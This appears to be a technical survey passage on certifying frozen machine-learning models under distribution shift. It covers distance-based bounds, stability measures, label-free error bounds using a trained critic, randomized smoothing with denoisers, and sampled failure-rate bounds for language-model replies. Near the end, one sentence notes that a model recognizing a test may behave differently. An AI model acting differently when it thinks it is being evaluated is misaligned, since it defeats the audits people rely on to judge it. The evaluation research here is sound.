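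In a test on artificial clusters of points, Weber and colleagues found their Hellinger bound much tighter than two Wasserstein bounds, including that of Sinha and colleagues. The Wasserstein bounds also grew looser as the networks became wider or deeper. The researchers moved all the points by the same amount, and the old and new clusters overlapped, so small movements also produced small Hellinger distances. With detailed images, small movements would often not produce small Hellinger distances.

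### The smallest change that breaks the model

Real shifts can combine new proportions with altered inputs. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, combine the two in a single measure, and reverse the question. Instead of fixing a radius and computing the worst loss, they fix an unacceptable loss r and compute the smallest change that would produce it. For n audit cases, the evaluator gives each case a weight wᵢ and an altered input xᵢ′, and minimizes

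(1/n) Σ [ a wᵢ ‖xᵢ′ − xᵢ‖² + b(wᵢ log wᵢ − wᵢ + 1) ],

subject to an average weight of 1 and a weighted average loss of at least r. The constants a and b are the prices of altering inputs and of changing proportions. Making a infinite allows only reweighting, and making b infinite allows only alterations. A higher minimum means a more stable model.

When the loss is an error rate, each correctly classified case affects the result through d, its squared distance to the nearest input that the model gets wrong. Suppose two versions of the message model both have an error rate of 0.11, the unacceptable rate is 0.25, and a = b = 1. In the first version, every correctly classified message has d = 1. The smallest shift that reaches the unacceptable rate then leaves the inputs unaltered and makes the existing mistakes more common, and its size is 0.077. In the second version, d is 0.1, so altering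 about 14% of the messages is enough to reach the unacceptable rate, and the size of the smallest shift falls to about 0.013. With reweighting alone, both versions would score 0.077, so allowing alterations reveals a difference that the Hellinger bound does not show.

The measure requires the distance from each case to the nearest mistake, which is as hard to compute for a deep network as the Wasserstein certificate. Blanchet and colleagues search for the nearest mistake by gradient ascent. If the search misses it, the distance is overestimated and the model looks more stable than it is.

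They used the measure on small networks with 16 hidden units that predict income from US census data, with 2,000 people for training and 2,000 for evaluation. Adversarial training made the networks most stable when the measure put a small penalty on altering inputs. A method that emphasizes examples with high loss worked best when the penalty on reweighting was small, and both methods beat ordinary training. Each method did best against the kind of change it is designed to handle, so the measure gives sensible results here, but this doesn't show that it predicts performance on later data.

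Blanchet and colleagues also allowed only one feature to change, to find the inputs to which a model is most sensitive. In the income model, one such input recorded whether a person was American Indian. The model's accuracy was 82% overall and 72% in the worst-performing racial group. Adversarial training aimed at that feature alone raised accuracy in the worst group more than training aimed at all the racial features. A customer could not do this training, but could use the finding to decide which groups to audit separately.

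### How large a shift should the certificate cover?

All these methods depend on numbers that cannot be determined from the old data, such as a subpopulation size α, a limit λ, a radius ρ or, in the stability measure, an unacceptable loss r and the penalty coefficients a and b. The loss r at least has a practical meaning, but it is much harder to say whether a hospital should expect a Hellinger distance of 0.1 or 0.3, or whether a stability score of 0.077 is good enough. Wasserstein distances and stability scores also depend on the scale of the inputs. Recording weight in grams instead of kilograms makes the difference between two patients' weights a thousand times as large, and its square a million times as large.

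The message company's expansion abroad shows how a wrong choice can mislead. If nothing changed within the four groups, the new mix of messages is at a Hellinger distance of 0.27 from the old one. The Hellinger bound at that radius is 0.43, compared with 0.24 from W_0.25 and an actual error rate of 0.20. If the company can tolerate an error rate of 0.25, the Hellinger certificate guarantees that rate only up to a radius of 0.13, so a company relying on it would have rejected an expansion that the model could handle. If the company had guessed a radius of 0.1 and relied on that, the certificate would not have applied to the expansion, although the error rate happened to stay below the bound.

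Estimating the Hellinger distance from samples of complex data is largely an open problem, according to Weber and colleagues. Computing it directly between two samples fails for continuous inputs, because the samples will almost never share an exact value and the result is 1 even when they come from the same population. The distance is easy to estimate only for a few named categories whose contents stay the same, as in the message example.

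Chen and Xia (2026) measure how outcomes have changed by pairing each new input mainly with nearby old ones. They also use Wasserstein distance to estimate how far the inputs themselves have moved. The usual estimate of this distance is far too high when there are many features, and more data barely helps because the excess shrinks only as N^(−1/d) for N cases and d features. With 20 features, halving the excess takes about a million times as much data. Chen and Xia therefore split each sample in two and measure the distance between its halves, which come from the same distribution. They subtract the squared distances between halves from the squared distances between the old and new samples, which removes most of the excess.

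They combine the two measures into one bound on the new loss:

R_new ≤ R_old + L_x S_x + L_y S_y.

S_x is the movement of the inputs and S_y is the average difference in outcomes between paired inputs. L_x and L_y limit how fast the loss can change with the input and with the outcome. The theorem of Gokavarapu and colleagues has no counterpart to the last term. For a large network, Chen and Xia measure movement in the model's internal features, so only the final layer needs a Lipschitz constant.

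A small network trained to predict the heat stability of proteins from 60 enzyme families was tested on 120 other families. The estimated bounds were mostly just above the actual errors, and the main cause of failure was that outcomes differed between families. For a larger network that recognizes objects in photographs, sketches and other styles of picture, the bounds were looser but followed the same trend as the errors.

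This does not settle which radius to choose for a new setting, because the method needs labeled cases from that setting. Anyone who has them can measure the frozen model's error on them directly, without a bound. With only unlabeled cases, an evaluator could still estimate how far the inputs have moved, but not whether the outcomes have changed. Gokavarapu and colleagues assume that the user sets the radius or supplies a valid confidence limit for it.

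The estimates are more useful for measuring shifts that have already happened. A hospital group could compare the sites where it has labeled records and use the largest difference as the radius for the next site. If the next shift and nine earlier ones are all equally likely to be the largest, the next has at most a 10% chance of exceeding the other nine. It also helps to tie the size of the shift to something observable, as Subbaswamy and colleagues did with test orders. A doctor may have no opinion on a subpopulation size of 39% but can judge whether another hospital might order twice as many tests.

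## Can unlabelled data from a new setting bound the error there?

A hospital considering a chest X-ray model often has thousands of its own images but no confirmed diagnoses for them. The company with the message-sorting model may have a month of unsorted phone transcripts. An evaluator can learn about the shift from these inputs instead of guessing its size in advance, as distance-based certificates require.

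Several tools use unlabeled inputs in this way. *A framework for evaluating clinical artificial intelligence systems without ground-truth annotations* (Kiyasseh, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) tests one called SUDO on skin images, tissue samples and clinical notes, and uses it to find unreliable predictions and to choose between models. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) builds on SUDO to rank six chest X-ray models at new hospitals. The highest rank correlation with the true order was 0.943, which for six models means that only one neighboring pair was swapped. A hospital could use such a ranking to pick a model, but it would still not know whether the top-ranked model was good enough.

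### Two labelings that fit the same data

Suppose all the old messages were written and all the new ones are phone transcripts. Two rules for the correct topics could both match every old label, even though one agrees with the model on every transcript and the other disagrees with it on every transcript. The model's error on the transcripts would be 0% under the first rule and 100% under the second, but the company would see the same data in both cases, however many transcripts it collected.

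The problem remains when old and new inputs overlap. Suppose a model diagnoses a disease whenever a certain sign is present. At the old hospital, half of the patients are sick, and the sign appears in 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, so the model's error rate is 20%. At the new hospital, 36% of patients have the sign, down from 60%. If patients with the sign are as likely to be sick as before, and so are patients without it, the model still misdiagnoses a quarter of the first group and an eighth of the second, and its new error rate is 17%. If instead the disease is rarer but the sign is as common as before among both the sick and the healthy, 10% of the new patients are sick and the error rate is 28%.

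*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example. It also proves that, without restrictions on the classifier, the old data and the new inputs determine the new accuracy only if, together with assumptions about the shift, they determine how likely each label is for each new input. Every method that works without new labels therefore depends on an assumption, stated or not. One such assumption is that old and new accuracy follow the linear relationship Miller and colleagues found.

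### Training a critic

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, base their bound on an assumption that is easy to state. For any rule g that assigns a label to every input, let D_P(g) be the share of old inputs on which g and the frozen model disagree, and D_Q(g) the share of new inputs. The disagreement discrepancy is

Δ(g) = D_Q(g) − D_P(g).

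If g is the true labeling rule y*, every disagreement is an error by the model, so the new error equals the old error plus Δ(y*). Nobody can compute Δ(y*) without new labels. Rosenfeld and Garg replace y* with a critic, a second classifier trained to make the discrepancy as large as possible:

1. Run the frozen model on the old and new inputs, record the score it gives each class, and set aside part of each dataset.
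2. On the rest, train a linear function of these scores to give the model's answer on old inputs and a different answer on new ones.
3. Repeat the training from several starting points, and keep the critic with the largest discrepancy on the data set aside.
4. On those same data, measure the model's old error and the critic's discrepancy, and add a term for sampling error.

With n old cases and m new inputs set aside, the bound is

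new error ≤ old error + Δ(g) + √((n + 4m) log(1/δ) / (2nm)).

It holds with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that Δ(y*) ≤ Δ(g).

Suppose the message company sets aside 5,000 labeled old messages and 5,000 unlabeled transcripts. The model's error on the old messages is 0.11, and the critic disagrees with the model on 3% of the old messages and 21% of the transcripts. The discrepancy is therefore 0.18, and the sampling term at 95% confidence is 0.039. The error on the transcripts is then at most 0.11 + 0.18 + 0.039, or about 0.33. A customer can do this through an API, as long as the API returns the class scores.

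### Why the bound is only "almost" provable

The bound depends on one unproven assumption, that Δ(y*) ≤ Δ(g). If the model misclassified 40% of the transcripts, Δ(y*) would be 0.29 and the bound of 0.33 would be wrong, but nothing in the unlabelled data would show this.

Rosenfeld and Garg argue that the assumption is plausible because the critic is optimized to disagree with the model on new data, while the true labels are not. They also cite evidence that simple functions of a network's internal features can classify well even after a large shift, so the true rule may be close to one a linear critic could represent. The critic's complexity has to be limited, because an unrestricted critic could learn to recognize transcripts and disagree with the model on all of them, which would make the bound useless. But when Rosenfeld and Garg restricted the critic to fewer and fewer dimensions of the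 features, the bounds became tighter and eventually failed.

They also point out that, apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the bound. The theorem therefore makes the bound no more certain than the assumption. It is useful because an evaluator can consider whether the assumption is likely to hold in a particular case.

The derivation also assumes that the same labeling rule applies to old and new data. If the company renames its products, the same message may belong under a different topic afterward. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, allow for this by adding the lowest combined error on the old and new data that any one rule in the class can achieve, but computing that term requires labels for the new data.

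### How often the bound held

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 image datasets, including the satellite images discussed earlier and the tumor images from different hospitals. They set δ to 1% and compared the bound with four estimators without guarantees. The simplest takes the model's average confidence as its accuracy. Another, by Garg and colleagues, picks a confidence threshold so that the share of old cases above it equals the model's accuracy on old cases. If the message model is right on 89% of old messages, and 89% of all old messages have a confidence above 0.6, the estimated accuracy on new messages is the share with a confidence above 0.6.

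| | New error at or below the prediction | Average gap between prediction and true error | Average shortfall when the prediction was too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12.2% | 10.6 points | 11.8 points |
| Difference of confidences | 16.7% | 10.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Confidence threshold | 30.0% | 6.7 points | 8.4 points |
| Optimal transport | 25.6% | 6.9 points | 8.5 points |
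| Critic on class scores | 98.9% | 15.0 points | 0.1 points |
| Critic on internal features | 100% | 28.1 points | none |
| Critic on class scores, no sampling term | 75.6% | 8.3 points | 7.2 points |

The percentages come from 90 tests, and the critic on class scores failed one of them. The estimators came closer to the true error on average but usually underestimated it, and by more when the true error was higher. Any method that relies on a model's confidence is unreliable when the model is confidently wrong on unfamiliar inputs. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li and Kamnitsas, 2026) reduces this problem for medical images by adjusting confidence separately for each class, which matters when one diagnosis is much rarer than another. The adjusted estimate is more accurate but is still not a bound on the error.

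A fairer comparison is with an estimator that has a safety margin. Rosenfeld and Garg learned a margin from all but one of the datasets and applied it to the one left out. They conclude that this makes the estimators less accurate than the critic, but their detailed results are closer. With a margin meant to cover 95% of cases, the optimal transport method covered 94.4% with an average gap of 14.0 points, slightly smaller than the critic's. When it failed, it missed by 6.5 points on average, much more than the critic did. Learning the margin also requires labeled data from several earlier shifts, which a hospital group might have but a single hospital would not.

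The critic did worse on models trained to make old and new inputs look alike internally, and the bound held in only 75% of those tests. If the critic cannot tell new inputs from old ones, it cannot disagree with the model on the new ones alone, so the discrepancy stays small whatever the true error is. This kind of training uses inputs from the new setting, so the problem matters mainly when a supplier has adapted the model to the customer's own data.

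Where old and new inputs overlap, training pushes the critic to agree and disagree at once. Mishra and Liu therefore give less weight to disagreement on new inputs that resemble old ones. In their tests, which added a dataset of online comments, the average gap fell from 15.3 to 11.9 points, but the share of valid bounds also fell, from 98.9% to 93.4%, which is too low for a nominal confidence of 99%.

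Nearly all of this evidence comes from images, where assuming a single labeling rule is safer than in tabular data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that research on label-free estimation mostly relies on strong assumptions about the source of a change. In hospital records, the mix of patients may change at the same time as errors appear in the data.

### A flaw in the critic's training

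Gradient-based training cannot maximize the number of disagreements directly, so it minimizes a smooth loss instead. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove that the loss used by Rosenfeld and Garg is inconsistent with more than two classes. A critic can minimize this loss perfectly without reaching the largest possible discrepancy, which can make the bound too low.

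The ideal critic disagrees with the model on every kind of input that is more common in the new data than in the old. In training, the agreement loss on old inputs is −log p, where p is the critic's probability for the model's answer. The disagreement loss on new inputs is log(1 + exp(s − s̄)), where s is the critic's score for that answer and s̄ is the average of its other scores. When the critic gives all K classes equal scores, the first loss pulls it toward the model's answer with strength (K − 1)/K, and the second pushes it away with strength 1/2. The trained critic therefore disagrees only on inputs that are at least 2(K − 1)/K times as common in the new data as in the old, which is 1.8 times for ten classes.

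Suppose the company sorts messages into ten topics, and questions about refunds rise from 10% of old messages to 15% of new ones. If the critic disagreed on all of them, it would add 5 points to the discrepancy. But the critic agrees on them because they are only 1.5 times as common as before, so the bound is 5 points lower. This problem disappears with two classes, because the pulls toward agreement and disagreement are equal. The theorem concerns critics of unlimited complexity, so it can't be used to calculate how much discrepancy a linear critic loses.

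Marchant and colleagues replace the disagreement loss with −log(1 − p). They state that the new loss is consistent, but their proof wrongly assumes that a top answer has a probability above one half. For the refund questions, the combined loss is lowest at p = 0.10/(0.10 + 0.15) = 0.4, no matter how the critic divides the remaining 0.6. With three topics, the critic could choose probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which minimize the loss even though its top answer is still the model's. Counting the critic as disagreeing whenever p is below one half would fix the proof.

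The replacement loss still worked better in practice. It gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of model and natural shift. On models trained to make old and new inputs look alike, the bound failed 6 times with the replacement loss and 13 times with the original. With either loss, bounds at high confidence levels failed more often than they should have.

Marchant and colleagues then let an attacker make small changes to some of the new images, chosen to push the bound below the true error. With half of the images altered, the replacement found the largest discrepancy of the three losses tested in every case. Some of the bounds failed anyway:

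| New images | Share altered | True error | Bound, original loss | Bound, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, changed color saturation | None | 8.8% | 15.4% | 37.6% |
| Small photographs, changed color saturation | Half | 29.0% | 14.3% | 31.6% |
| Satellite images, 2016–2018 | None | 47.1% | 74.5% | 95.3% |
| Satellite images, 2016–2018 | Half | 71.7% | 69.7% | 92.5% |
| Familiar object classes, new subtypes | None | 46.5% | 48.4% | 44.2% |
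| Familiar object classes, new subtypes | Half | 69.7% | 44.9% | 47.0% |
| Household objects, ordinary photographs | None | 24.6% | 97.4% | 100% |

Each row comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. But much of the replacement's reliability clearly comes from its looser bounds. A bound of 100% never fails, but it is useless to a buyer because no error rate can exceed 100%.

### When to collect labels instead

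A few hundred labels usually give a better bound on the overall error rate than unlabelled data does. If a hospital labels 100 randomly chosen cases of its own, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 99% upper limit about 15 percentage points above the observed error. This margin matches the critic's average gap at the same confidence level and requires no assumption about the shift. With 300 labels, the margin falls to 9 points.

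The critic is more useful when labels would arrive too late or when there are many settings to check. It takes two years, for example, to find out whether a defendant reoffends within two years. A supplier with 200 hospital customers would need 60,000 labels to test 300 cases at each, but it could compute a bound for each hospital from unlabeled data and start labeling where the bounds are highest. The supplier should also label some cases at hospitals with low bounds, because a bound can be low even when the assumption has failed.

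A few hundred labels may not be enough for guarantees about each class. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that return a list of plausible labels. For 95% joint confidence that the lists include the right label at least 90% of the time in each of ten classes, its procedure needs at least 57 labeled cases per class before it can rule out any label. Unlabeled inputs cannot replace these labeled cases unless something is known about the shift.

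An evaluator with a few labels can also combine them with the unlabeled data. Prediction-powered inference averages a predicted loss over all the new inputs, then uses the labeled cases to correct for the average error in those predictions. The more predictable the loss is, the fewer labels the evaluator needs. In the message example, knowing the true error rate of each of the four groups lowers the variance from 0.098 to 0.087, so the company would need only about 11% fewer labels. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) extends the method to labeled cases that differ systematically from the unlabeled ones, as they would if doctors had confirmed diagnoses only for patients who seemed ill. The evaluator must then specify whether the error rate should describe the unlabeled patients or all patients.

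## Can a wrapper give a frozen model guarantees it lacks?

An evaluation may show that a model is too fragile to use, for instance because a change too small for a person to see can flip its answer. A customer who cannot retrain the model can still build a wrapper, a program that alters each input before the model receives it and then combines the model's answers. Together, the model and wrapper can have a provable kind of stability even if the model alone has none.

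### Voting under noise

The main technique is randomized smoothing. The wrapper makes many copies of an input, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the frozen model on all of them and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can alter the input without changing that answer. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every pixel. The model gives answer A on a share p_A of all possible noisy copies, and any other answer on at most a share p_B. The vote then remains A for every change smaller than

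R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)],

where the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. In practice, evaluators set p_B to its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, which simplifies the radius to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Changing the input shifts all of its noisy copies by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new distributions of copies overlap heavily, so the vote cannot change much. For a given p_A, the worst-case model has a flat boundary between its answers, perpendicular to the shift. After a shift of length d, that model still answers A on a fraction Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ) of the copies, which stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The proof doesn't depend on the model's architecture or size, so it also covers a model behind an API.

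For example, suppose σ is 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and the model answers "stop sign" on 90,000 of 100,000 noisy copies. The 99.9% lower confidence limit for p_A is 0.897, so the radius is 0.5 × 1.265, or about 0.63. An attacker could then change one pixel by 63% of its range, or 1,000 pixels by 2% each, without changing the winning answer. If the model instead answers "stop sign" on 90 of only 100 copies, the lower limit drops to 0.775 and the radius to 0.38. Even with a unanimous vote, the certified radius cannot exceed 1.5σ with 100 copies, or about 3.8σ with 100,000.

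The certificate describes the vote over all possible noise, which nobody can compute exactly. The wrapper instead samples a limited number of noisy copies and abstains when the two leading answers are too close. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' wrapper abstained on 12% of pictures with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. Within the radius, an attacker cannot reverse the full vote but may be able to push it close enough to a tie to make the wrapper abstain.

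### Why a denoiser is needed

A large radius requires the model to recognize noisy inputs, and a model trained on clean photographs usually doesn't. Cohen and colleagues avoided this problem by training their classifiers on noisy images. On ImageNet, their system classified 49% of the pictures correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. This percentage, called the certified accuracy, was 4% when Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, applied the same certification procedure to an ordinary pretrained ResNet-50.

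Salman and colleagues fixed this by placing a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, in front of the classifier. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and classifier together count as a single model. Training the denoiser to preserve the classifier's answer gave better certificates than training it only to restore the original pixels, although the restored pictures contained strange artifacts. This training uses gradients from the classifier, which an API customer lacks, so for that case they trained the denoiser on substitute classifiers. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose to 33% with access to the gradients and 31% without it.

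They also wrapped four commercial image-recognition services, from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, and obtained better certificates with a denoiser than without one. To limit the cost, they used 100 pictures and 100 noisy copies of each. With only 100 copies, they could not certify a radius above 0.38 at σ = 0.25 and 99.9% confidence.

Two years later, *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) replaced the custom denoiser with an off-the-shelf diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise from pictures. A diffusion model takes as input √a × picture + √(1 − a) × noise, where a depends on the step. The wrapper selects the step at which (1 − a)/a = σ², multiplies the noisy copy by √a, and runs the model once to estimate the clean picture. Running the usual many steps lowered accuracy, because each step adds fresh noise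 and the model fills in realistic details that were not in the original.

The table compares certified accuracies at several radii. The last row takes the best result at each radius from the specially trained classifiers in their comparison:

| | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 | ImageNet, 1.5 | CIFAR-10, 0.25 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on noisy images, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 29% | 61% | 43% | 22% |
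| Frozen classifier, custom denoiser, 2020 | 33% | 14% | 6% | 56% | 41% | 19% |
| Frozen classifier, diffusion model, 2022 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 76.7% | 63.0% | 32.1% |
| Best classifier trained for smoothing, to 2022 | 57.0% | 44.6% | 39.8% | 74.9% | 63.4% | 39.8% |

Some of the improvement came from the classifier, which was trained on a much larger set of images. With a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 55.7% instead of 63.0%. The wrapper also makes the model less accurate on unaltered images. The ImageNet classifier's accuracy was 88.6% by itself, but with the wrapper it fell to 82.8% at σ = 0.25 and 60.0% at σ = 1.

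### Errors that the denoiser introduces

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, explain part of this loss. If the wrapper adds noise σe to a picture x and the diffusion model estimates it as σê, the classifier receives

x + σ(e − ê).

The error in the estimate remains in the picture and tends to grow with σ. The wrapper therefore creates its own distribution shift, because it gives the classifier pictures unlike those it was trained on.

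To fix this, they search for noise that makes the classifier's loss especially high after denoising, then fine-tune the classifier on the resulting images. On ImageNet at a radius of 1.5, certified accuracy was 40% with the frozen classifier, 49% after fine-tuning on random noise, and 56% after fine-tuning on the high-loss noise. These figures come from 100 images, so each has a standard error of about 5 points. At a radius of 0.5, the new method reached 74%, not much above the 71.1% that Carlini and colleagues got with a larger frozen classifier and less noise.

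A customer who cannot fine-tune the classifier can still use a better denoiser. Carlini and colleagues tried a multi-step denoiser that adds no fresh noise. At σ = 1, it raised accuracy on denoised CIFAR-10 pictures from 50.8% to 54.0%, but needed 35 runs of the diffusion model per copy instead of one. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) also leaves a pretrained classifier unchanged and guides the denoiser through several steps. Voting over several denoised versions of the same noisy copy increases the winning share on pictures that the classifier usually gets right, which enlarges their certificates.

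### What the certificate covers and what it costs

The certificate applies only to the wrapped system, as Salman and colleagues point out. If a hospital certifies that system and then sends patients' images straight to the original model to save time, the guarantee does not apply. The wrapped system and the original model also give different answers, so an evaluator cannot draw definite conclusions about the wrapped system from a W_α estimate for the original and has to repeat the audit.

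Each noisy copy requires one run of the denoiser and one of the classifier. A prediction from 100 copies takes 100 calls to the model, and a certificate usually takes 10,000 to 100,000. The CIFAR-10 system of Carlini and colleagues processed 825 images per second, so certifying one image with 100,000 copies would take about two minutes.

*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) shows that far fewer copies are often enough. A user may only need to know whether the radius is at least 0.5. With σ = 0.5, this requires a vote share above Φ(1), or 84.1%. One of Voráček's methods checks the vote after 2, 4, 8, 16 copies and so on, allowing an error probability of 0.001/(k(k + 1)) at the check after 2^k copies. These probabilities add up to 0.001, so the result has 99.9% confidence whenever the sampling stops. Once a small separate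 batch has identified the leading answer, 64 unanimous copies would be enough. Inputs close to the threshold still need many more. *RRISE* (2026) notes that such methods reduce the average computation but still need repeated noisy runs for every input, which is a problem when answers are needed quickly.

### From single inputs to shifted distributions

A certificate for one picture has little value to a buyer who wants to know how accurate the system will be next year. Mangal and colleagues prove that certified accuracy at radius ε is a lower bound on accuracy after any shift that moves each input by at most ε. The proof assumes that the true label stays the same within that distance and that inputs with different labels are at least 2ε apart. The 71.1% in the table comes from 1,000 pictures, so Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the system would be right at least about 67%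 of the time if every picture changed by up to 0.5.

An evaluator can combine this result with subgroup evaluation by assigning a loss of 1 to every case that the wrapped system gets wrong or fails to certify. W_α for that loss then bounds the error rate when the mix of cases changes and each input also moves by up to ε.

A limit on every input is restrictive, because a change in lighting may alter some photographs a lot and others hardly at all. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, limit the average movement instead, which is a Wasserstein distance with labels held fixed. Their wrapper adds noise to each input once and returns the model's answer without a vote. If an input moves by a distance d, the chance of a correct answer changes by at most ψ(d), the largest difference in probability that the old and new noise clouds can give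 to any event. For Gaussian noise,

ψ(d) = 2Φ(d/(2σ)) − 1.

This function rises more and more slowly, so its average over all inputs is at most its value at the average distance. If that distance is at most ε, then

accuracy after the shift ≥ accuracy before the shift − ψ(ε),

where both accuracies are those of the wrapped system. The noise makes the chance of a correct answer change gradually with the input, so the evaluator does not need the network's Lipschitz constant. At σ = 0.5, an average movement of 0.1 lowers accuracy by at most 8 points, but the bound for a movement of 0.5 is 38 points.

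The method is more useful when the noise matches the expected change. To prepare for new cameras, the wrapper can randomly multiply an image's red, green and blue values by powers of two. If the exponents have a standard deviation of 1 and the new cameras make red 15% stronger, the exponent for red shifts by 0.2 and accuracy falls by at most 8 points. The same color change could be very large when measured pixel by pixel. For changes in hue, the wrapper can rotate the image's hue by an angle chosen uniformly from the whole color circle. Any further rotation leaves the distribution of noisy images unchanged, so the guarantee is equally strong for small and large hue changes.

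This guarantee also takes much less computation, because each audit case needs only one noisy copy. Kumar and colleagues used 100,000 samples to certify accuracy on CIFAR-10 in about 25 seconds, whereas Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a single CIFAR-10 image. But Kumar and colleagues tested classifiers trained with the relevant noise. Their claim that the method can make any model provably robust is true of the bound, but a frozen model that handles the noise badly starts from a low accuracy. The evaluator also has to describe the change to the input mathematically, and they leave changes in weather or facial expressions to future work.

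### Certified training or certification afterwards?

Mangal and colleagues want certification built into training partly because fast certifiers rely on approximations that fail to certify many inputs on which an ordinary model is robust. Training can shape a network so that the approximation becomes accurate. For example, if a two-class model decides by the sign of a score f(x) with Lipschitz constant K, its answer cannot change within a distance of |f(x)|/K. Multiplying the layers' constants in an ordinary network gives a K so large that this radius is too small to be useful. If no layer increases distances, K is at most 1, and a single run gives both the answer and a certificate that holds with certainty.

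Mangal and colleagues cite a proof that a perfectly accurate function exists for which this quick check gives the exact radius, provided inputs with different labels are far enough apart. The proof doesn't show that training will find that function, and in 2023 attempts to find it still used fairly small networks. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) have since trained networks of this kind with 1 to 2 billion parameters. On ImageNet they improved certified accuracy at a radius of 1 by up to 8 points over earlier Lipschitz-based models, and accuracy was still rising with size. Their design uses neither convolution nor attention, the core mechanism of transformers, so a customer cannot get the same guarantee by converting an existing pretrained transformer.

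For someone who cannot train the model, the relevant comparison is between a wrapper and no certificate, or between the current model and one they could buy. Mangal and colleagues argue that certifying a model after training gives weak results, but much of their evidence concerns certifiers that analyze the network's internal calculations, which smoothing does not do. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, the frozen system of Carlini and colleagues had a certified accuracy 14 points above the best classifier trained for smoothing, although its classifier also had the advantage of broader pretraining.

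Training matters more for larger changes. At a radius of 3, the best specially trained classifier in the same comparison reached 23.4% and the frozen system 13.1%. Hedayatnia and colleagues also gained more from fine-tuning at a radius of 1.5 than at 0.5. Certified training has a speed advantage too. Mangal and colleagues consider smoothing too slow to certify each answer while a system is in use. A customer with a frozen model could instead certify a sample of audit cases in advance and use the smaller vote for daily predictions, but would have no certificate for any individual patient.

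## How are such certificates made for language models?

A classifier gives one answer to each input, which an evaluator can compare with a correct label. Suppose the message company buys a language model to draft replies to its customers. Many replies would be acceptable, so the company has to define what counts as a failure, such as promising a refund that it does not owe. A grader then decides whether each reply is a failure. The grader can be a person, a program that looks for forbidden text, or another language model.

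The same prompt can also produce a good reply on one occasion and a bad one on the next, because the model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities. Each prompt x therefore has its own failure probability, q(x). If D is the distribution of prompts that customers send, the average failure rate is

p = E_{x∼D}[q(x)].

In the earlier notation, q(x) is the conditional risk μ(Z) when Z is the entire prompt. An average failure rate of 3% could mean that the model fails on 3% of tries at every prompt, or that it always fails on 3% of prompts and never on the others. With this Z, W_0.03 is 3% in the first case and 100% in the second.

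This affects how the company should sample. Suppose all the failures come from 3% of prompts. If the company generates ten replies to each of 30 prompts, it has a 40% chance of including none of those prompts in its sample. If it instead generates one reply to each of 300 different prompts, the chance is about 0.01%.

### Choosing the prompts

If the company has a record of real customer messages, it can draw prompts from it. For a new service or an unusual situation, it has to construct them. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for describing distributions of prompts. The evaluator writes a short program that draws a random prompt, sends it to the model and passes the response to a grader.

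The prompts come from a graph, a network of items and the relations between them. In a medical example, a program picks a random drug, a disease that the drug treats, and a disease that makes the drug dangerous to take. It puts the two diseases into a question that asks for the drug. The graph contains the correct answer, so a simple text comparison can grade the response. To test a longer conversation, the program follows a random path through a graph of related questions and asks them in turn.

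Each run must be independent of the others and follow the same rules. If a language model grades the responses, it must therefore grade each one without context from earlier ones, and it must not be updated during the test. Constructed prompts should also resemble real ones, partly because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently.

The distribution should also include superficial variations. *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks on which typing errors or layout changes lower a model's accuracy without changing the meaning for a human reader. A company that tests only neatly typed prompts could miss such failures.

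### From a sample to a bound

Suppose the company draws n prompts from D and the grader reports k failures. The exact binomial limit, or Clopper–Pearson limit, is the failure rate at which the chance of k or fewer failures is 5%. With no failures, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the formula used earlier for small groups. For 300 prompts, this is 1.0%. If 15 of the prompts came from Finnish customers, the limit for that group is 18%, or 33% with a Bonferroni correction for 20 groups of that size.

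The overall limit gives a tighter bound than the corrected one. Dividing it by the group's share, as before, gives a failure rate of at most 0.01/0.05 = 20% for every group that makes up 5% of prompts, so W_0.05 is also at most 20%. To bring the limit for Finnish customers down to 1%, the company would need to test 299 Finnish prompts without a failure. It can write or generate these prompts, as in the persona audits described earlier.

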